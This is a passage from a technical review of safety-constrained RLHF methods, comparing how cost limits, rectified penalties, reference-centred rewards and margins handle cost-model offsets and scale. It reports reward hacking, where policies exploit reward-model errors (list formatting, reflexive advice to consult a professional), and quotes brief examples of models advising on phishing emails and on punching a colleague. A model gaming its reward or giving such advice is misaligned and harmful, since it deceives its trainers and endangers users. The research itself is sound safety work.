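The responses and the annotators' comparisons are the same in all three rows. Because one multiplier applies to every prompt, the change affects legal and medical answers equally. A fixed weighted sum would have produced the same policy each time.

The average also depends on how far below zero the harmless responses fall. Safety labels do little to determine this when annotators call every response to a prompt safe. Suppose half the prompts are harmless and their responses have an average cost of −5. Under a limit of 0, responses to the other half can then average +5. If longer training of the cost model lowered the harmless average to −10, the other half could average +10, even though no response's cost had changed sign.

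### Fixed weights and three rounds of training

To test whether an adjustable multiplier is worthwhile, Dai and colleagues also trained policies on $r - \nu C$ with seven fixed weights $\nu$: 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100. GPT-4 compared each policy's responses with those of the starting model. The two lowest weights and the three highest improved either helpfulness or harmlessness at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 gave a better balance, but Safe RLHF did better than these on both.

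The exact solution doesn't predict this advantage. If training ends with a multiplier of 1.4, for example, a fixed weight of 1.4 has the same optimal policy. The best fixed weight may have been between the ones tested, or changing the weight during training may help because training stops short of the optimum. The code's rescaling of the KL penalty could also contribute. The experiment more clearly supports a practical advantage, which is that one run with a limit can replace a search over weights, although the developer still has to choose the limit.

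Over three rounds, the share of responses that crowdworkers labelled harmful fell from 53.08% for the starting model to 2.45%. Human judges also rated the policy 364 Elo points more helpful, so the drop was not simply the result of more refusals. Because these judgements come from people, they are better evidence about harm than any average cost.

But these results don't isolate the effect of the limit. Each round also brought new labels and new reward and cost models, the later rounds added prompts from the researchers' attacks on the model, and the researchers tightened the limit after the first round. Some of the evaluation prompts came from the same attacks, though these were held out of training. A fairer test would train a policy with fixed weights on reward and cost, using the same three rounds of data. The closest comparison covers only the first round, where ordinary RLHF on a single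 overall preference improved harmlessness much less than Safe RLHF did.

### Safe responses can offset harmful ones

In *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, Peng, Guo and colleagues object that a policy can meet a limit on average cost and still give unsafe responses. Suppose its response to one prompt has a cost of −10 and its response to another has a cost of +5. The average is −2.5, which meets a limit of 0, but the second response is unsafe. They call this "safety compensation", and it can happen even when the cost model is accurate. If a cost is the log-odds that an annotator would label the response unsafe, the second response has a 99% chance of that label. Making the first response even safer doesn't help the person who receives the second.

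With no lower bound on costs, almost every response could be harmful. Ninety-nine responses with a cost of 0.1 and one with a cost of −9.9 average to zero. If no cost is below $-M$, then Markov's inequality gives

$$P(C \ge t) \le \frac{M - d}{M + t} \qquad \text{for } t > -M.$$

Costs in Safe RLHF run from roughly −20 to 20. With $M = 20$, a limit of 0 on average cost guarantees only that at most 80% of responses have a cost of 5 or more, and a limit of −3 lowers this to 68%. Real policies do much better than these worst cases.

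Liu, Zheng and Sun (2024), in *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization*, report a policy closer to the worst case. They set a limit of 0 and sampled five responses to each of 2,000 prompts. The policy they judged best had an average cost of −0.58 ± 16.70. If 16.70 is a standard deviation and the costs are roughly normally distributed, about 49% of the responses had positive costs. By the same estimate, the first-round Safe RLHF policy, at −11.64 ± 10.14, would have about 13%. Peng and colleagues counted 9% for that policy on a different test set, so the approximation seems reasonable.

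Peng and colleagues also tested compensation directly. They chose sets of training prompts on which the same starting model had an average cost above, near or below zero. On the set with an average below zero, the model met the limit before training began, although nearly half its responses had positive costs. Training on that set with a limit on average cost did not make the model any safer. The choice of prompts was also enough to put the same starting model on either side of the limit.

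### Penalising only positive costs

Their remedy is to replace the cost with its positive part:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y) - \lambda \max(C(x,y),\,0)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}.$$

A response with a cost of −10 now contributes 0, so it can't offset another response's +5. The average of numbers that are never negative is zero only if all of them are zero, so requiring a zero average is the same as requiring every response to have a cost of zero or less. The multiplier rises in proportion to the average positive cost and never falls. In each batch, responses with costs of zero or less train the policy on helpfulness alone, and the rest train it on both helpfulness and cost.

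Peng and colleagues compared this method, which they call RePO, with Safe RLHF, using two starting models. The table shows their results, with the change in helpfulness measured from the starting model.

| Policy | Average cost | Cost of zero or less | Safe according to GPT-4 | Change in helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B, start | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% | |
| Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% | −0.71 |
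| RePO | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% | +1.01 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, start | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% | |
| Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% | −1.20 |
| RePO | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% | +0.16 |

The second and third columns come from the cost model used in training, which tends to score any policy trained against it too favourably. GPT-4's judgements are more independent and also show large gains, on prompts mostly chosen to elicit dangerous or hateful answers.

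RePO differed from Safe RLHF in more than the rectified penalty, although Peng and colleagues treat their comparison as a test of that penalty alone. For Alpaca-7B, they used the Safe RLHF policy that Dai's group had released. For Llama, they trained both policies but used a learning rate 2.5 times as high for RePO. They also multiplied RePO's helpfulness signal by 0.05 and its cost signal by 1, and list no such adjustment for Safe RLHF. In the Llama run, they kept Safe RLHF's multiplier at 1 or above even when the policy met the limit, which may explain why the policy ended almost 7 points under a limit of 0 while losing helpfulness. The rectified penalty probably helps, since it targets the responses that an average overlooks, but how much it helps is uncertain.

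Like a gate, the penalty works correctly only if the cost model's zero is in the right place on every prompt. If the model scores medical answers 3 points too high and legal answers 3 points too low, a harmless medical answer that should score −1 scores 2 and is penalized, while a harmful legal answer that should score 2 scores −1 and is not. If the model scores even refusals above zero on some topic, as Pandit and colleagues found, no policy can bring the penalty to zero. The multiplier then rises to its cap, which was 15 for Alpaca-7B and 80 for Llama, and the penalty applies at that strength to responses on any topic that score above zero.

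In return, the penalty doesn't depend on how far below zero the harmless responses fall. Rescaling the costs by $a$ also matters little, because it multiplies their positive parts by $a$, and changing $\lambda$ can compensate for that. The choice therefore depends on the cost model's errors. A limit on the average works if the offsets cancel across prompts, while the rectified penalty suits a cost model that reliably puts each response on the correct side of zero.

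### Choosing a limit by measurement

A limit of zero means little for a cost model trained only on comparisons. Chittepu and colleagues trained cost models this way for two chatbots and set the limit at −4 for Llama-3.2-3B and 0.8 for Qwen-2.5-3B. Their method leaves the chatbot's weights alone. It estimates the multiplier from 2,000 prompts with 20 sampled responses each, then answers new prompts by picking the best of 20 responses according to $r - \lambda C$. They tried a range of limits for Llama:

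| Limit | Multiplier | Average cost reached |
|---|---|---|
| −3.0 | 0 | −3.50 |
| −3.5 | 0.07 | −3.64 |
| −4.0 | 0.61 | −4.13 |
| −4.5 | 17.37 | −4.52 |
| −5.0 | No solution | |

The limits that both have an effect and can be met fall within a range of about one and a half points. A limit of 0 would have had no effect, and a limit of −5 cannot be met.

Chittepu and colleagues explain that Llama needed a stricter limit because its average cost was already low. But a low average on this scale is not evidence of safety. With a multiplier of 0, the selected responses had an average cost of −3.5, yet Safe RLHF's unified cost model rated responses chosen in this way as highly harmful. The limit of −4 therefore required a modest improvement over what the chatbot already did.

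Du, Kong and Srikant (2025), in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, obtain the average from safety labels instead. Their algorithm trains the policy on comparisons for a given multiplier, because offsets cancel at that step. It uses labels only to update the multiplier, which depends on where the zero of the cost scale lies. For each update, it samples responses from the current policy and collects labels from several annotators on whether each response is safe. It then converts the share who answer "unsafe" into log-odds and averages the results over responses.

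The drawback is that the method needs fresh labels at every iteration. Many annotators must also judge each response, because a unanimous verdict gives infinite log-odds. Du and colleagues avoided this labeling in their experiments by either fixing the multiplier or estimating costs with Safe RLHF's public cost model. The second option brings back that model's zero point. Their theorem bounds how far the average cost can exceed the limit, so low-cost responses can still offset high-cost ones.

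Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, use measured limits for a different purpose. Pushing a reward score too high eventually makes responses worse, and they want training to stop before that happens. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes a version of the procedure in which researchers first train policies to maximise a reward model without a KL penalty, and plot the scores against those of a more trusted evaluator. They use the plot to find the reward score beyond which further gains no longer reflect better responses. A second run then brings the policy's average reward to that target while keeping the policy close to its starting point. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues did this for several component rewards, replacing hand-set weights with targets and multipliers.

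Targets found this way don't need a meaningful zero, because if an offset or a change of scale moved the turning point, a developer could find it by measuring again. But each target applies only to one trained reward model and one mix of prompts, and finding it requires an evaluator good enough to serve as the standard. A developer could set a cost limit in the same way, by having people label responses from several policies and finding the average cost at which the share of harmful responses becomes acceptable.

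### High confidence and worst cases

An average measured on a sample may be low by luck. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, guard against this with a method called HC-RLHF. They set aside some prompts before training, then train under a deliberately pessimistic limit that adds a multiple of the costs' standard deviation to their average. Finally, the policy answers the reserved prompts. From $m$ responses with average cost $\bar C$ and standard deviation $s$, the method calculates an upper confidence bound:

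$$U = \bar C + \frac{s}{\sqrt m}\, t_{1-\delta,\,m-1},$$

where $t_{1-\delta,\,m-1}$ is a quantile of Student's $t$ distribution. If $U$ is above the limit, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found" instead of a policy. The probability of returning a policy whose true average cost breaks the limit is then at most about $\delta$, which the developer chooses.

The test removes one source of error but still checks only the average cost. The policy from Liu and colleagues has an average cost of −0.58 and a spread of 16.70. If $\delta$ is 5%, then with 1,000 reserved responses $U$ is +0.29 and the policy fails a limit of 0. With 10,000 responses, $U$ is −0.31 and the policy passes, even if nearly half its responses have positive costs.

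The more serious problem is that the cost model's zero point is arbitrary. HC-RLHF trains the model only on comparisons, because Chittepu and colleagues deliberately left out the label terms that Safe RLHF uses. Adding a constant to every cost could therefore make a passing policy fail or a harmful one pass. The proof is valid for whatever cost function the test uses, so it can't establish that a policy is safe unless someone has first tied the limit to actual harm.

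Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, turn to the rare, severe failures that an average can hide. Their method, RAD, compares the full distribution of the policy's costs with that of the reference policy. The aim is first-order stochastic dominance, which here means that the new policy's cost is no higher at any quantile: its median cost is no higher, nor is the cost that only 1% of its responses exceed, and so on. Let $Q_\pi(q)$ be the cost below which a share $q$ of the policy's responses fall. Training requires

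$$\int_0^1 \max\big(Q_{\text{ref}}(q) - Q_\pi(q),\,0\big)\,dq \;\ge\; \kappa,$$

where $\kappa$ is the required improvement. A developer can also give the upper quantiles more weight, to focus on the worst responses.

This condition counts reductions in cost but not increases. Suppose every response from the reference policy has a cost of 0, while the new policy has a cost of −2 for 90% of responses and +20 for the other 10%. The integral is 1.8, so the new policy satisfies a requirement of $\kappa = 1$, even though its tail is much worse and its average cost is higher, at 0.2. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that a large integral doesn't by itself certify dominance. Swapping the two quantile functions and requiring the resulting integral to be zero would certify it.

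A constant offset cancels because it shifts both distributions equally. Offsets that vary by prompt can change how two policies compare, because RAD pools the costs from all prompts before it computes quantiles. For example, if the reference policy's costs are 0 and 4 on two prompts and the new policy's are 3 and 1, the new policy has the lower worst cost, 3 instead of 4. Adding 4 to every cost on the first prompt changes the reference policy's costs to 4 and 4 and the new policy's to 7 and 1, so the new policy now has the higher worst cost, 7 instead of 4. A method that concentrates on the tail may therefore focus on the topics with the highest offsets.

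RAD's experiments are more encouraging than its formal guarantee. Chittepu and colleagues report responses that are less harmful than Safe RLHF's, including on HarmBench, a separate set of harmful requests, with competitive helpfulness. Tests beyond cost scores are necessary because a change in those scores doesn't always appear in other measures. In the best-of-20 experiments with Llama, raising the multiplier from 0 to 0.6 and then to 2.0 clearly changed cost scores but barely changed GPT-4o-mini's harmlessness grades. Those grades had a correlation of 0.73 with its helpfulness grades, so Chittepu and colleagues suspect that the judge merged the two qualities. That explanation is plausible, but it doesn't confirm that the responses became less harmful.

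HC-RLHF's approach would tell a developer more about harm if the final test used human labels instead of cost scores. If annotators labelled 20 of 1,000 reserved responses unsafe, the developer could be 95% confident that the true share was below about 3%. This bound would not depend on the cost model's zero point or scale, and safe responses could not offset unsafe ones. It would hold only for prompts like those in the test and for the annotators' standard of harm.

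## Does measuring each score against a reference response remove the offset problem?

A reward model's offset is the same for every response to a prompt, so subtracting one response's score from another's removes it. This gives developers a way to set a zero without collecting safety labels. They choose a reference response for each prompt, such as a polite refusal, score it with the same reward model, and subtract its score from the others:

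$$\big(r(x,y) + c(x)\big) - \big(r(x,y_{\text{ref}}) + c(x)\big) = r(x,y) - r(x,y_{\text{ref}}).$$

A response's centred score is its score minus the reference response's score. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this is the log-odds that an annotator would prefer the response to the reference, so a centred score of zero means the annotator is equally likely to prefer either.

The safety model gave two cooking responses 4 and 3, and two drug-dose responses −1 and −3. Suppose it gives a refusal 3 on the cooking prompt and 2 on the drug-dose prompt. Subtracting the refusal's score gives centred scores of 1 and 0 for cooking, and −3 and −5 for drug doses. Adding 5 to every drug-dose score also raises the refusal's score to 7, so the centred scores stay at −3 and −5.

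Offsets can't affect a gate, a minimum or a product that receives only centred scores, even if the offsets vary by prompt. But a centred score of zero means that a response scores the same as the reference, wherever the reference happens to fall. Safe RLHF set its zero at an imaginary response on the border between safe and unsafe, but a real reference response may be far from that border.

### One constant for all prompts

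The simplest precursor subtracts only the average score of a set of human-written reference texts. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained a reward model on comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts, then shifted its scores so that the human-written summaries averaged zero. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, did the same for InstructGPT, using responses written by their labellers. They explain that they can choose the shift freely because adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the training loss.

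Subtracting the average score of the human-written responses shifts every score by the same amount, so it doesn't remove offsets that vary by prompt. If the human-written responses score 5 on half the prompts and 1 on the other half, purely because of these offsets, subtracting the average of 3 leaves them at +2 and −2, on opposite sides of a threshold at zero.

The shift also sets a fairly modest standard. In the summarisation study, a score of zero means about as good as a typical Reddit user's summary, and people preferred the summaries of a small model trained on human feedback to the human-written ones 61% of the time. Neither team needed a higher standard, because each trained its policy on one reward model, whose offset doesn't affect the optimal policy.

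### A separate shift for each prompt

In *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback Using Contrastive Rewards*, Shen and colleagues (2024) sample several responses to each prompt from the starting model before training, score them, and subtract those scores from the reward. This removes prompt-dependent offsets too. They report that human annotators preferred the method to ordinary PPO by about 20% across various tasks.

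The gain is surprising because subtracting an amount that depends only on the prompt doesn't change the optimal policy. Wang and colleagues, who proposed the log-sigmoid transformation discussed earlier, tried centring alone on a helpfulness task and found no change in performance.

Both results could be right. Centring reduces the random variation in training updates, which may help a run that stops before reaching the optimum. It also removes reward differences between prompts, which could weaken the KL penalty in training code that whitens rewards, as Llama 2's does. A developer could weaken the penalty more directly by lowering $\beta$.

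### Turning "better than the reference" into a reward

Centring does more when a non-linear step follows it. Wang and colleagues derive theirs by first asking what an aligned model should produce. Let $G = 1$ mean that a response is good. The goal is a model that writes the responses the reference policy would write, given that they are good. By Bayes' rule, this is

$$\pi(y\mid x, G=1) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\; p(G=1\mid x,y).$$

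A developer may want a stronger or weaker preference for good responses, so the derivation raises the last factor to the power $1/\beta$. Training on a reward $u$ with a KL penalty of strength $\beta$ gives an optimal policy proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{u/\beta}$. The two expressions match when

$$u(x,y) = \log p(G=1\mid x,y).$$

The remaining step is to define "good". For a reward model trained on labels of single responses, the score is already the log-odds of a good label, so $u = \log\sigma(r)$ and no reference is necessary. Comparisons provide no such probability. Wang and colleagues therefore call a response good if an annotator would prefer it to the reference, which has probability $\sigma(r - r_{\text{ref}})$. The reward becomes

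$$u(x,y) = \log\sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y_{\text{ref}})\big).$$

This function is nearly a straight line for responses that score far below the reference and flattens towards zero for responses far above it, so the policy gains much more from improving a bad response than a good one.

Suppose one response beats the reference 99% of the time and another beats it 99.9% of the time. With raw scores and $\beta = 1$, the second response's probability relative to the first increases by a factor of $\frac{0.999/0.001}{0.99/0.01}$, or about 10. With the transformed reward, the factor is $0.999/0.99$, or about 1.01. If the reference is already good, people would hardly notice the difference between the two responses, and the reward model may not measure it reliably, so a factor of 10 would push the policy hard towards what may be noise.

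### Good on every property

With several reward models, the goal becomes a response that is good on every property. Separate models give only the probability of being good on each one, so Wang and colleagues need a further assumption. For a given prompt and response, whether a judge finds the response good on one property must be independent of the verdicts on the others. The probabilities then multiply, and their logarithms add:

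$$u(x,y) = \sum_i \log\sigma\big(r_i(x,y) - r_i(x,y_{\text{ref},i})\big).$$

Each property can have its own reference response. The rule is equivalent to ranking responses by a product of probabilities, which have a natural zero that raw scores lack.

In the earlier example of compensation, a response that beats the reference 90% of the time on both qualities has the same raw sum as one that beats it 99% of the time on one quality and 45% on the other. The transformed rewards correspond to a probability of being good on both qualities, which is $0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$ for the first response and $0.99 \times 0.45 \approx 0.45$ for the second. With $\beta = 1$, the balanced response therefore gains a factor of 1.8 over the other.

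The two verdicts are unlikely to be exactly independent. For example, an annotator who dislikes a careless medical answer may judge it both unhelpful and harmful. But this dependence often makes little difference. However much the verdicts overlap, the probability of being good on both qualities is between 80% and 90% for the balanced response and between 44% and 45% for the other.

The independence assumption matters more when verdicts are divided. A response that passes 60% of the time on each quality could be good on both between 20% and 60% of the time. One that passes 40% of the time on one quality and 95% on the other could be good on both between 35% and 40% of the time. If the verdicts are independent, the figures are 36% and 38%, which puts the second response slightly ahead, but a modest positive correlation would reverse the order. To measure this correlation, a developer would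 need the same annotators to judge both qualities of the same responses.

### How well the transformation works

Wang and colleagues tested the method on Bai and colleagues' helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. They used half of each dataset to train a reward model with 220 million parameters and the other half to supply prompts for alignment. The policy was a small version of Google's PaLM 2. They evaluated its responses with a larger reward model trained on the same comparisons and, for single properties, also with a larger PaLM 2 model.

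When the experiment optimized for harmlessness alone, the reference was a canned refusal along the lines of "I can't answer that". A refusal is a poor standard for helpfulness, so the helpfulness reference was the 85th percentile of the starting model's scores on the same prompt. The reward then flattens at a level that is good but achievable for the model. In both cases the transformed reward did better than the raw one at every KL divergence tested. It also reduced two habits that the reward models scored too highly, formatting answers as lists and telling people to consult a professional.

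The baseline for the combined reward was a weighted sum of raw scores, using the best of nine weights. A response counted as a win if it scored above the starting model's median on both qualities. The transformed sum won more often, both with best-of-$k$ sampling and with reinforcement learning. It had an advantage even when the policy had moved little from its starting point. Reward hacking (raising scores by exploiting the reward model's mistakes) is slight at that stage, so the early advantage probably comes from rewarding balance. The advantage grew much larger as training continued and optimizing the raw scores led to more reward hacking.

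The comparison somewhat favours the transformation, because it is designed to improve nearly the same thing that the evaluation measures. In the best-of-$k$ experiment, its references were the starting model's medians on both qualities, which were also the thresholds for a win. The gap might have been smaller if the evaluation had measured average quality. The reinforcement learning also used only prompts from the helpfulness dataset, so its results don't show how the method handles requests designed to elicit harm.

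The most direct evidence about offsets comes from an ablation in which Wang and colleagues applied the log-sigmoid to raw helpfulness scores without subtracting a reference. This performed worse than ordinary training on the raw reward. They give two reasons. First, each prompt has its own offset, so a score of zero doesn't represent the same quality on every prompt. Second, if zero is too low for a prompt, the reward flattens before the responses are good, and if it is too high, the flattening never takes effect.

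Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, also found that centring helps. They trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model with several S-shaped transformations of one reward, and the centred versions consistently beat the uncentred ones. They argue that this is because the policy starts out as the reference policy, so its centred scores begin near zero, where these curves are steepest and the policy learns fastest.

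Fu and colleagues' results for the log-sigmoid were less favourable. In their main test, training on the raw reward made the model collapse, and it won only 0.1% of length-adjusted comparisons with the model before this training. The log-sigmoid, with the 85th percentile as its reference, prevented most of this damage but still won only 47.6%, slightly worse than without the training. Their preferred reward, the plain sigmoid $\sigma(r - r_{\text{ref}})$, won 70.8%, and one reference response per prompt was enough. However, Wang and colleagues compared policies at similar KL divergences, whereas Fu and colleagues compared them after one pass through the data.

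If the plain sigmoid is used as a safety reward, making a response far worse barely lowers its reward once it is clearly worse than the reference, so a small gain in helpfulness could outweigh the loss. For example, a response that beats the reference 1% of the time and one that beats it 0.01% of the time differ by only 0.0099 in reward, compared with 4.6 under the log-sigmoid. This drawback could not have appeared in Fu and colleagues' experiments, which used a single reward.

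### The choice of reference is a choice of weight

The slope of the transformed reward shows how much a small improvement counts:

$$\frac{d}{dr}\log\sigma(r - r_{\text{ref}}) = \sigma(r_{\text{ref}} - r).$$

This weight is the probability that an annotator would prefer the reference. It is close to 1 for a response that scores well below the reference and close to 0 for one that scores well above it. Choosing a safety reference that is easier to beat therefore reduces the weight on safety.

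In the earlier comparison of rules, response A scored 2.0 for helpfulness and −0.5 for safety, and response B scored 1.0 for both. Here we keep those scores, set the helpfulness reference to 0, and vary the safety reference.

| Score of the safety reference | A is good on both | B is good on both | Higher reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7% | 20% | B |
| 0 | 33% | 53% | B |
| −3 | 81% | 72% | A |

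With the easiest reference, both responses are almost certain to count as safe, so the choice between them depends on helpfulness. The safety model and its scores are the same in every row.

Wang and colleagues recognise this and use references in place of weights, but they chose those references partly from a search over weights. Equal weights had worked best for the raw sum in best-of-$k$ sampling, so they used the median as the reference for both qualities. In reinforcement learning the best weight on helpfulness had been 0.6, so they raised the helpfulness reference to the 75th percentile. They say that further tuning might improve on these choices. The developer therefore still has to decide how much helpfulness to give up for safety, although a standard such as "better than a refusal" is easier to discuss than a weight of 0.4.

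Centring also leaves each model's scale unchanged. If every safety score halves, including the reference's, a response that beat the reference 99% of the time appears to beat it only 91%. The transformed reward uses these figures as real probabilities, so it relies on the reward model being well calibrated.

### Thresholds on raw scores

Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, have the same aim but use no reference responses. They borrow from economics the idea that a person with little bread values another loaf much more than a person with plenty. Each reward model gets a threshold $\tau$, the lowest satisfactory score. Above it, further gains count for less and less, and below it, each lost point can count for more than one. In the version they chose, the harmlessness score $s$ becomes

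$$\begin{cases} \log(s - \tau + 1) & \text{if } s > \tau,\\ 2(s - \tau) & \text{if } s \le \tau,\end{cases} \qquad \tau = 0,$$

and the helpfulness score is added unchanged.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues chose their threshold by grid search. They trained policies with 24 combinations of settings for the harmlessness score, including thresholds of −10, −1, 0 and 5, and kept the combination with the highest average win rate for helpfulness and harmlessness on validation data, as judged by a larger Gemma model. They consider a threshold found by experiment more principled and scalable than Wang and colleagues' prompt-by-prompt reference. It also takes less computation, because there are no reference responses to sample or score. But a single threshold can correct only an offset that is the same for every prompt. The harmlessness model was trained on comparisons, so a score of zero may mean different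 things on different prompts. Wang and colleagues' uncentred version did badly in that situation.

On test data, the chosen transformation won 75% of the harmlessness comparisons that weren't ties and 52% of the helpfulness ones. If each tie counts as half a win, the figures are 61% and 52%.

The full results also include an unplanned control, because some settings in the search leave the curve straight, so the transformation only adds a constant to one model's scores. A constant can't change the optimal policy, so the policies trained with these settings should have matched the baseline, which used the plain sum. The table shows how often the judge preferred each policy to the baseline on test data, again counting ties as half.

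| Change to the reward | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen transformation of harmlessness | 61% | 52% |
| Add 3 to every helpfulness score | 60% | 52% |
| Add 1 to every harmlessness score | 49% | 63% |
| Add 10 to every harmlessness score | 55% | 51% |
| Subtract 5 from every harmlessness score | 55% | 52% |
| No change | 50% | 50% |

Adding 3 to every helpfulness score did almost as well as the chosen transformation. The reported standard errors are about one percentage point, so they evidently leave out variation between training runs. A shift may also affect training, because the algorithm subtracts a learned estimate of the expected reward, which takes time to adjust. Either way, the main result is weak evidence for the transformation.

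The baseline may have been easy to beat. When asked about hot dog toppings, it replied with pleasantries and a disclaimer that it was not a doctor. Running each setting several times with different random seeds would show whether the transformation itself helps.

The search also suggests that a misplaced threshold could reduce helpfulness. Raising the threshold from 0 to 5, with the other chosen settings unchanged, reduced the helpfulness figure from 52% to 17%. We would expect such a drop if more responses fell below the threshold, where harmlessness counts double. If a retrained harmlessness model scored every response 5 points lower, keeping the threshold at 0 would have the same effect. However, the settings that tripled the penalty below a threshold of 5 showed no such drop, so chance may have contributed here as well.

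### Limits relative to the starting model

A reference can also fix the zero of a limit on average safety. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, require the policy's average safety score to exceed the reference policy's by a margin $b$:

$$\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[s(x,y)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[s(x,y)\big]\Big] \ge b.$$

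An offset $c(x)$ adds the same amount to both inner averages, so it cancels on every prompt, whatever the mix of topics.

In the earlier example with medical and legal prompts, the share of risky responses under a limit on average cost ranged from 20% to 80% as the mix of prompts changed. The reference policy gave risky responses half the time. If the limit had instead capped average cost at the reference policy's level, the multiplier would have been 1 and the share of risky responses 50% for every mix.

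For a fixed safety model and a fixed set of prompts, a margin is equivalent to an absolute limit, as Huang and colleagues point out. The absolute limit is $b$ plus the reference policy's average score. If retraining the safety model changes the offset of its scores, a developer has to find a new absolute limit but can keep the same margin. A change in scale still requires a new value for any margin other than zero, as it does for an absolute limit.

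Huang and colleagues' method finds the multiplier before training the policy. It samples responses from the reference policy, scores them, and uses the exact solution of the KL-penalised problem to predict the average safety each multiplier would produce. The developer then trains once, on a weighted sum with the chosen multiplier. Huang and colleagues tested this on a 7-billion-parameter Alpaca model, using Safe RLHF's public reward and cost models, with the sign of the cost reversed to make a safety score. They predicted safety from 128 responses to each of 1,000 prompts.

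| Multiplier | Predicted gain in safety score | Measured gain, 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | −1.42 | −1.48 to −0.90 |
| 0.35 | 0.09 | 0.02 to 0.67 |
| 0.50 | 1.20 | 1.24 to 1.91 |
| 0.75 | 2.82 | 2.49 to 3.07 |
| 0.90 | 3.47 | 3.61 to 4.14 |
| 1.13 | 4.24 | 3.89 to 4.38 |
| 1.25 | 4.54 | 4.10 to 4.67 |
| 2.00 | 5.39 | 5.00 to 5.39 |

Six of the eight predictions fall within the measured interval, and in the other two the policy was safer than predicted. The formula therefore works well in practice, at least as measured by the safety model that the method used in training. Huang and colleagues also had GPT-4 compare responses, and report that their policies were the safest of those tested at any level of helpfulness.

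A second version of the method needs no reward models. It trains one policy for helpfulness alone and one for safety alone, directly on comparisons, and computes each score from how far that policy's probabilities have moved from the reference policy's. These scores lack the term $\log Z(x)$, which no one can compute and which depends only on the prompt. The term therefore cancels when one response's score is subtracted from another's for the same prompt, so this version can enforce a relative limit but not an absolute one. It did slightly worse than the first version, which Huang and colleagues attribute mainly to less accurate scores.

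### When the reference is unsafe

A margin guarantees improvement, but improving on a bad starting point may not be enough. The Alpaca model in Huang and colleagues' experiments was a very low standard. When a user asked whether to punch a colleague in the face or the stomach, it gave advice on how to choose.

When asked how to write a phishing email, the original model gave instructions. The policy trained with a multiplier of 2, the largest in the table, first said that this can't be done legally, then described how such emails imitate a company's style and frighten people into replying quickly. Its answer is better than the original model's and reads partly as a warning, but many annotators would still label it unsafe.

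Peng and colleagues measured an average cost of 6.24 for an Alpaca-7B starting model on their own test prompts. Lowering that by 5.39, the largest gain predicted in the table, would leave an average cost of 0.85, still on the unsafe side of Safe RLHF's threshold of zero. The prompts differ, so this comparison is only rough. A margin also applies to the average, so large gains on some prompts can offset a lack of improvement on others.

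The log-sigmoid reward has a related problem when the safety reference is the starting model's median, as in Wang and colleagues' combined experiments. Suppose a safety model's zero is correct, so its scores are the log-odds that a response is safe. The starting model's responses have a median score of −3 on a prompt about drug doses and 4 on a cooking prompt. A refusal scores 4 on both. The table gives the slope of the safety reward, which is the weight training puts on making a given response slightly safer.

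| Response | Safety score | Weight with the median as reference | Weight with a refusal as reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug-dose answer, 27% likely to be safe | −1 | 12% | 99% |
| Cooking answer, 95% likely to be safe | 3 | 73% | 73% |

With the median as the reference, the dangerous answer counts as a success because most of the starting model's answers were worse. Training then puts little weight on making it safer and considerable weight on improving a cooking answer that was already fine. The reference is easiest to beat on the prompts where the starting model behaves worst. Percentiles of the starting model's scores are a reasonable standard for helpfulness, where the aim is to do better than before, but a poor one for safety.

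A canned refusal avoids this, because its safety doesn't depend on how the starting model behaves. It is probably the best reference tried so far for a safety score, but the safety model still has to score it correctly. If the model underrates the refusal by 2 points on some topic, every centred score on that topic is 2 points too high. Subtracting a reference therefore replaces the arbitrary offset with a new one, equal to the model's error in scoring the reference.

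Such errors are plausible. In Pandit and colleagues' tests, Safe RLHF's cost model gave a positive cost to a refusal to help someone trick officials into revealing data. A stock refusal may also differ in style from the responses in the training comparisons, which would make its score less reliable. Averaging the scores of several differently worded refusals would reduce errors caused by wording, but not a general tendency to misjudge refusals on a topic.

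Percentile references can introduce new errors. Wang and colleagues trained two more models to predict the average and spread of the starting model's scores on each prompt from 64 sampled responses. They then calculated the percentile from those predictions, assuming the scores follow a bell curve. The offset cancels only to the extent that the predictions are accurate. If the predicted average for a prompt is one point too low, the reward flattens one point too early on that prompt, as it would with an uncorrected offset.

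To check a reference, developers could ask annotators to label the reference responses safe or unsafe, topic by topic, and to compare a sample of them with the policy's responses. If people prefer a response to a reference refusal 30% of the time but the centred score implies 70%, the reward model's score is wrong for at least one of the two. A canned refusal needs few labels because the same text serves for many prompts. If the reference is a percentile, annotators would have to judge sampled responses whose scores lie close to it, because there is no single text to label.

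## Does rescaling each score by its own spread make scores comparable?

Subtracting a reference response's score removes a reward model's offset but not its scale. Two procedures are meant to remove both by comparing each score with the scores of many other responses to the same prompt. Percentile calibration replaces a score with its rank among the reference policy's responses. Group normalisation subtracts the average score of a group of sampled responses and divides by their standard deviation. With either procedure, each model's offset and scale no longer affect the result. But how much helpfulness a gain in safety is worth now changes from prompt to prompt, depending on how much the sampled scores vary.

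### Percentiles among the starting model's responses

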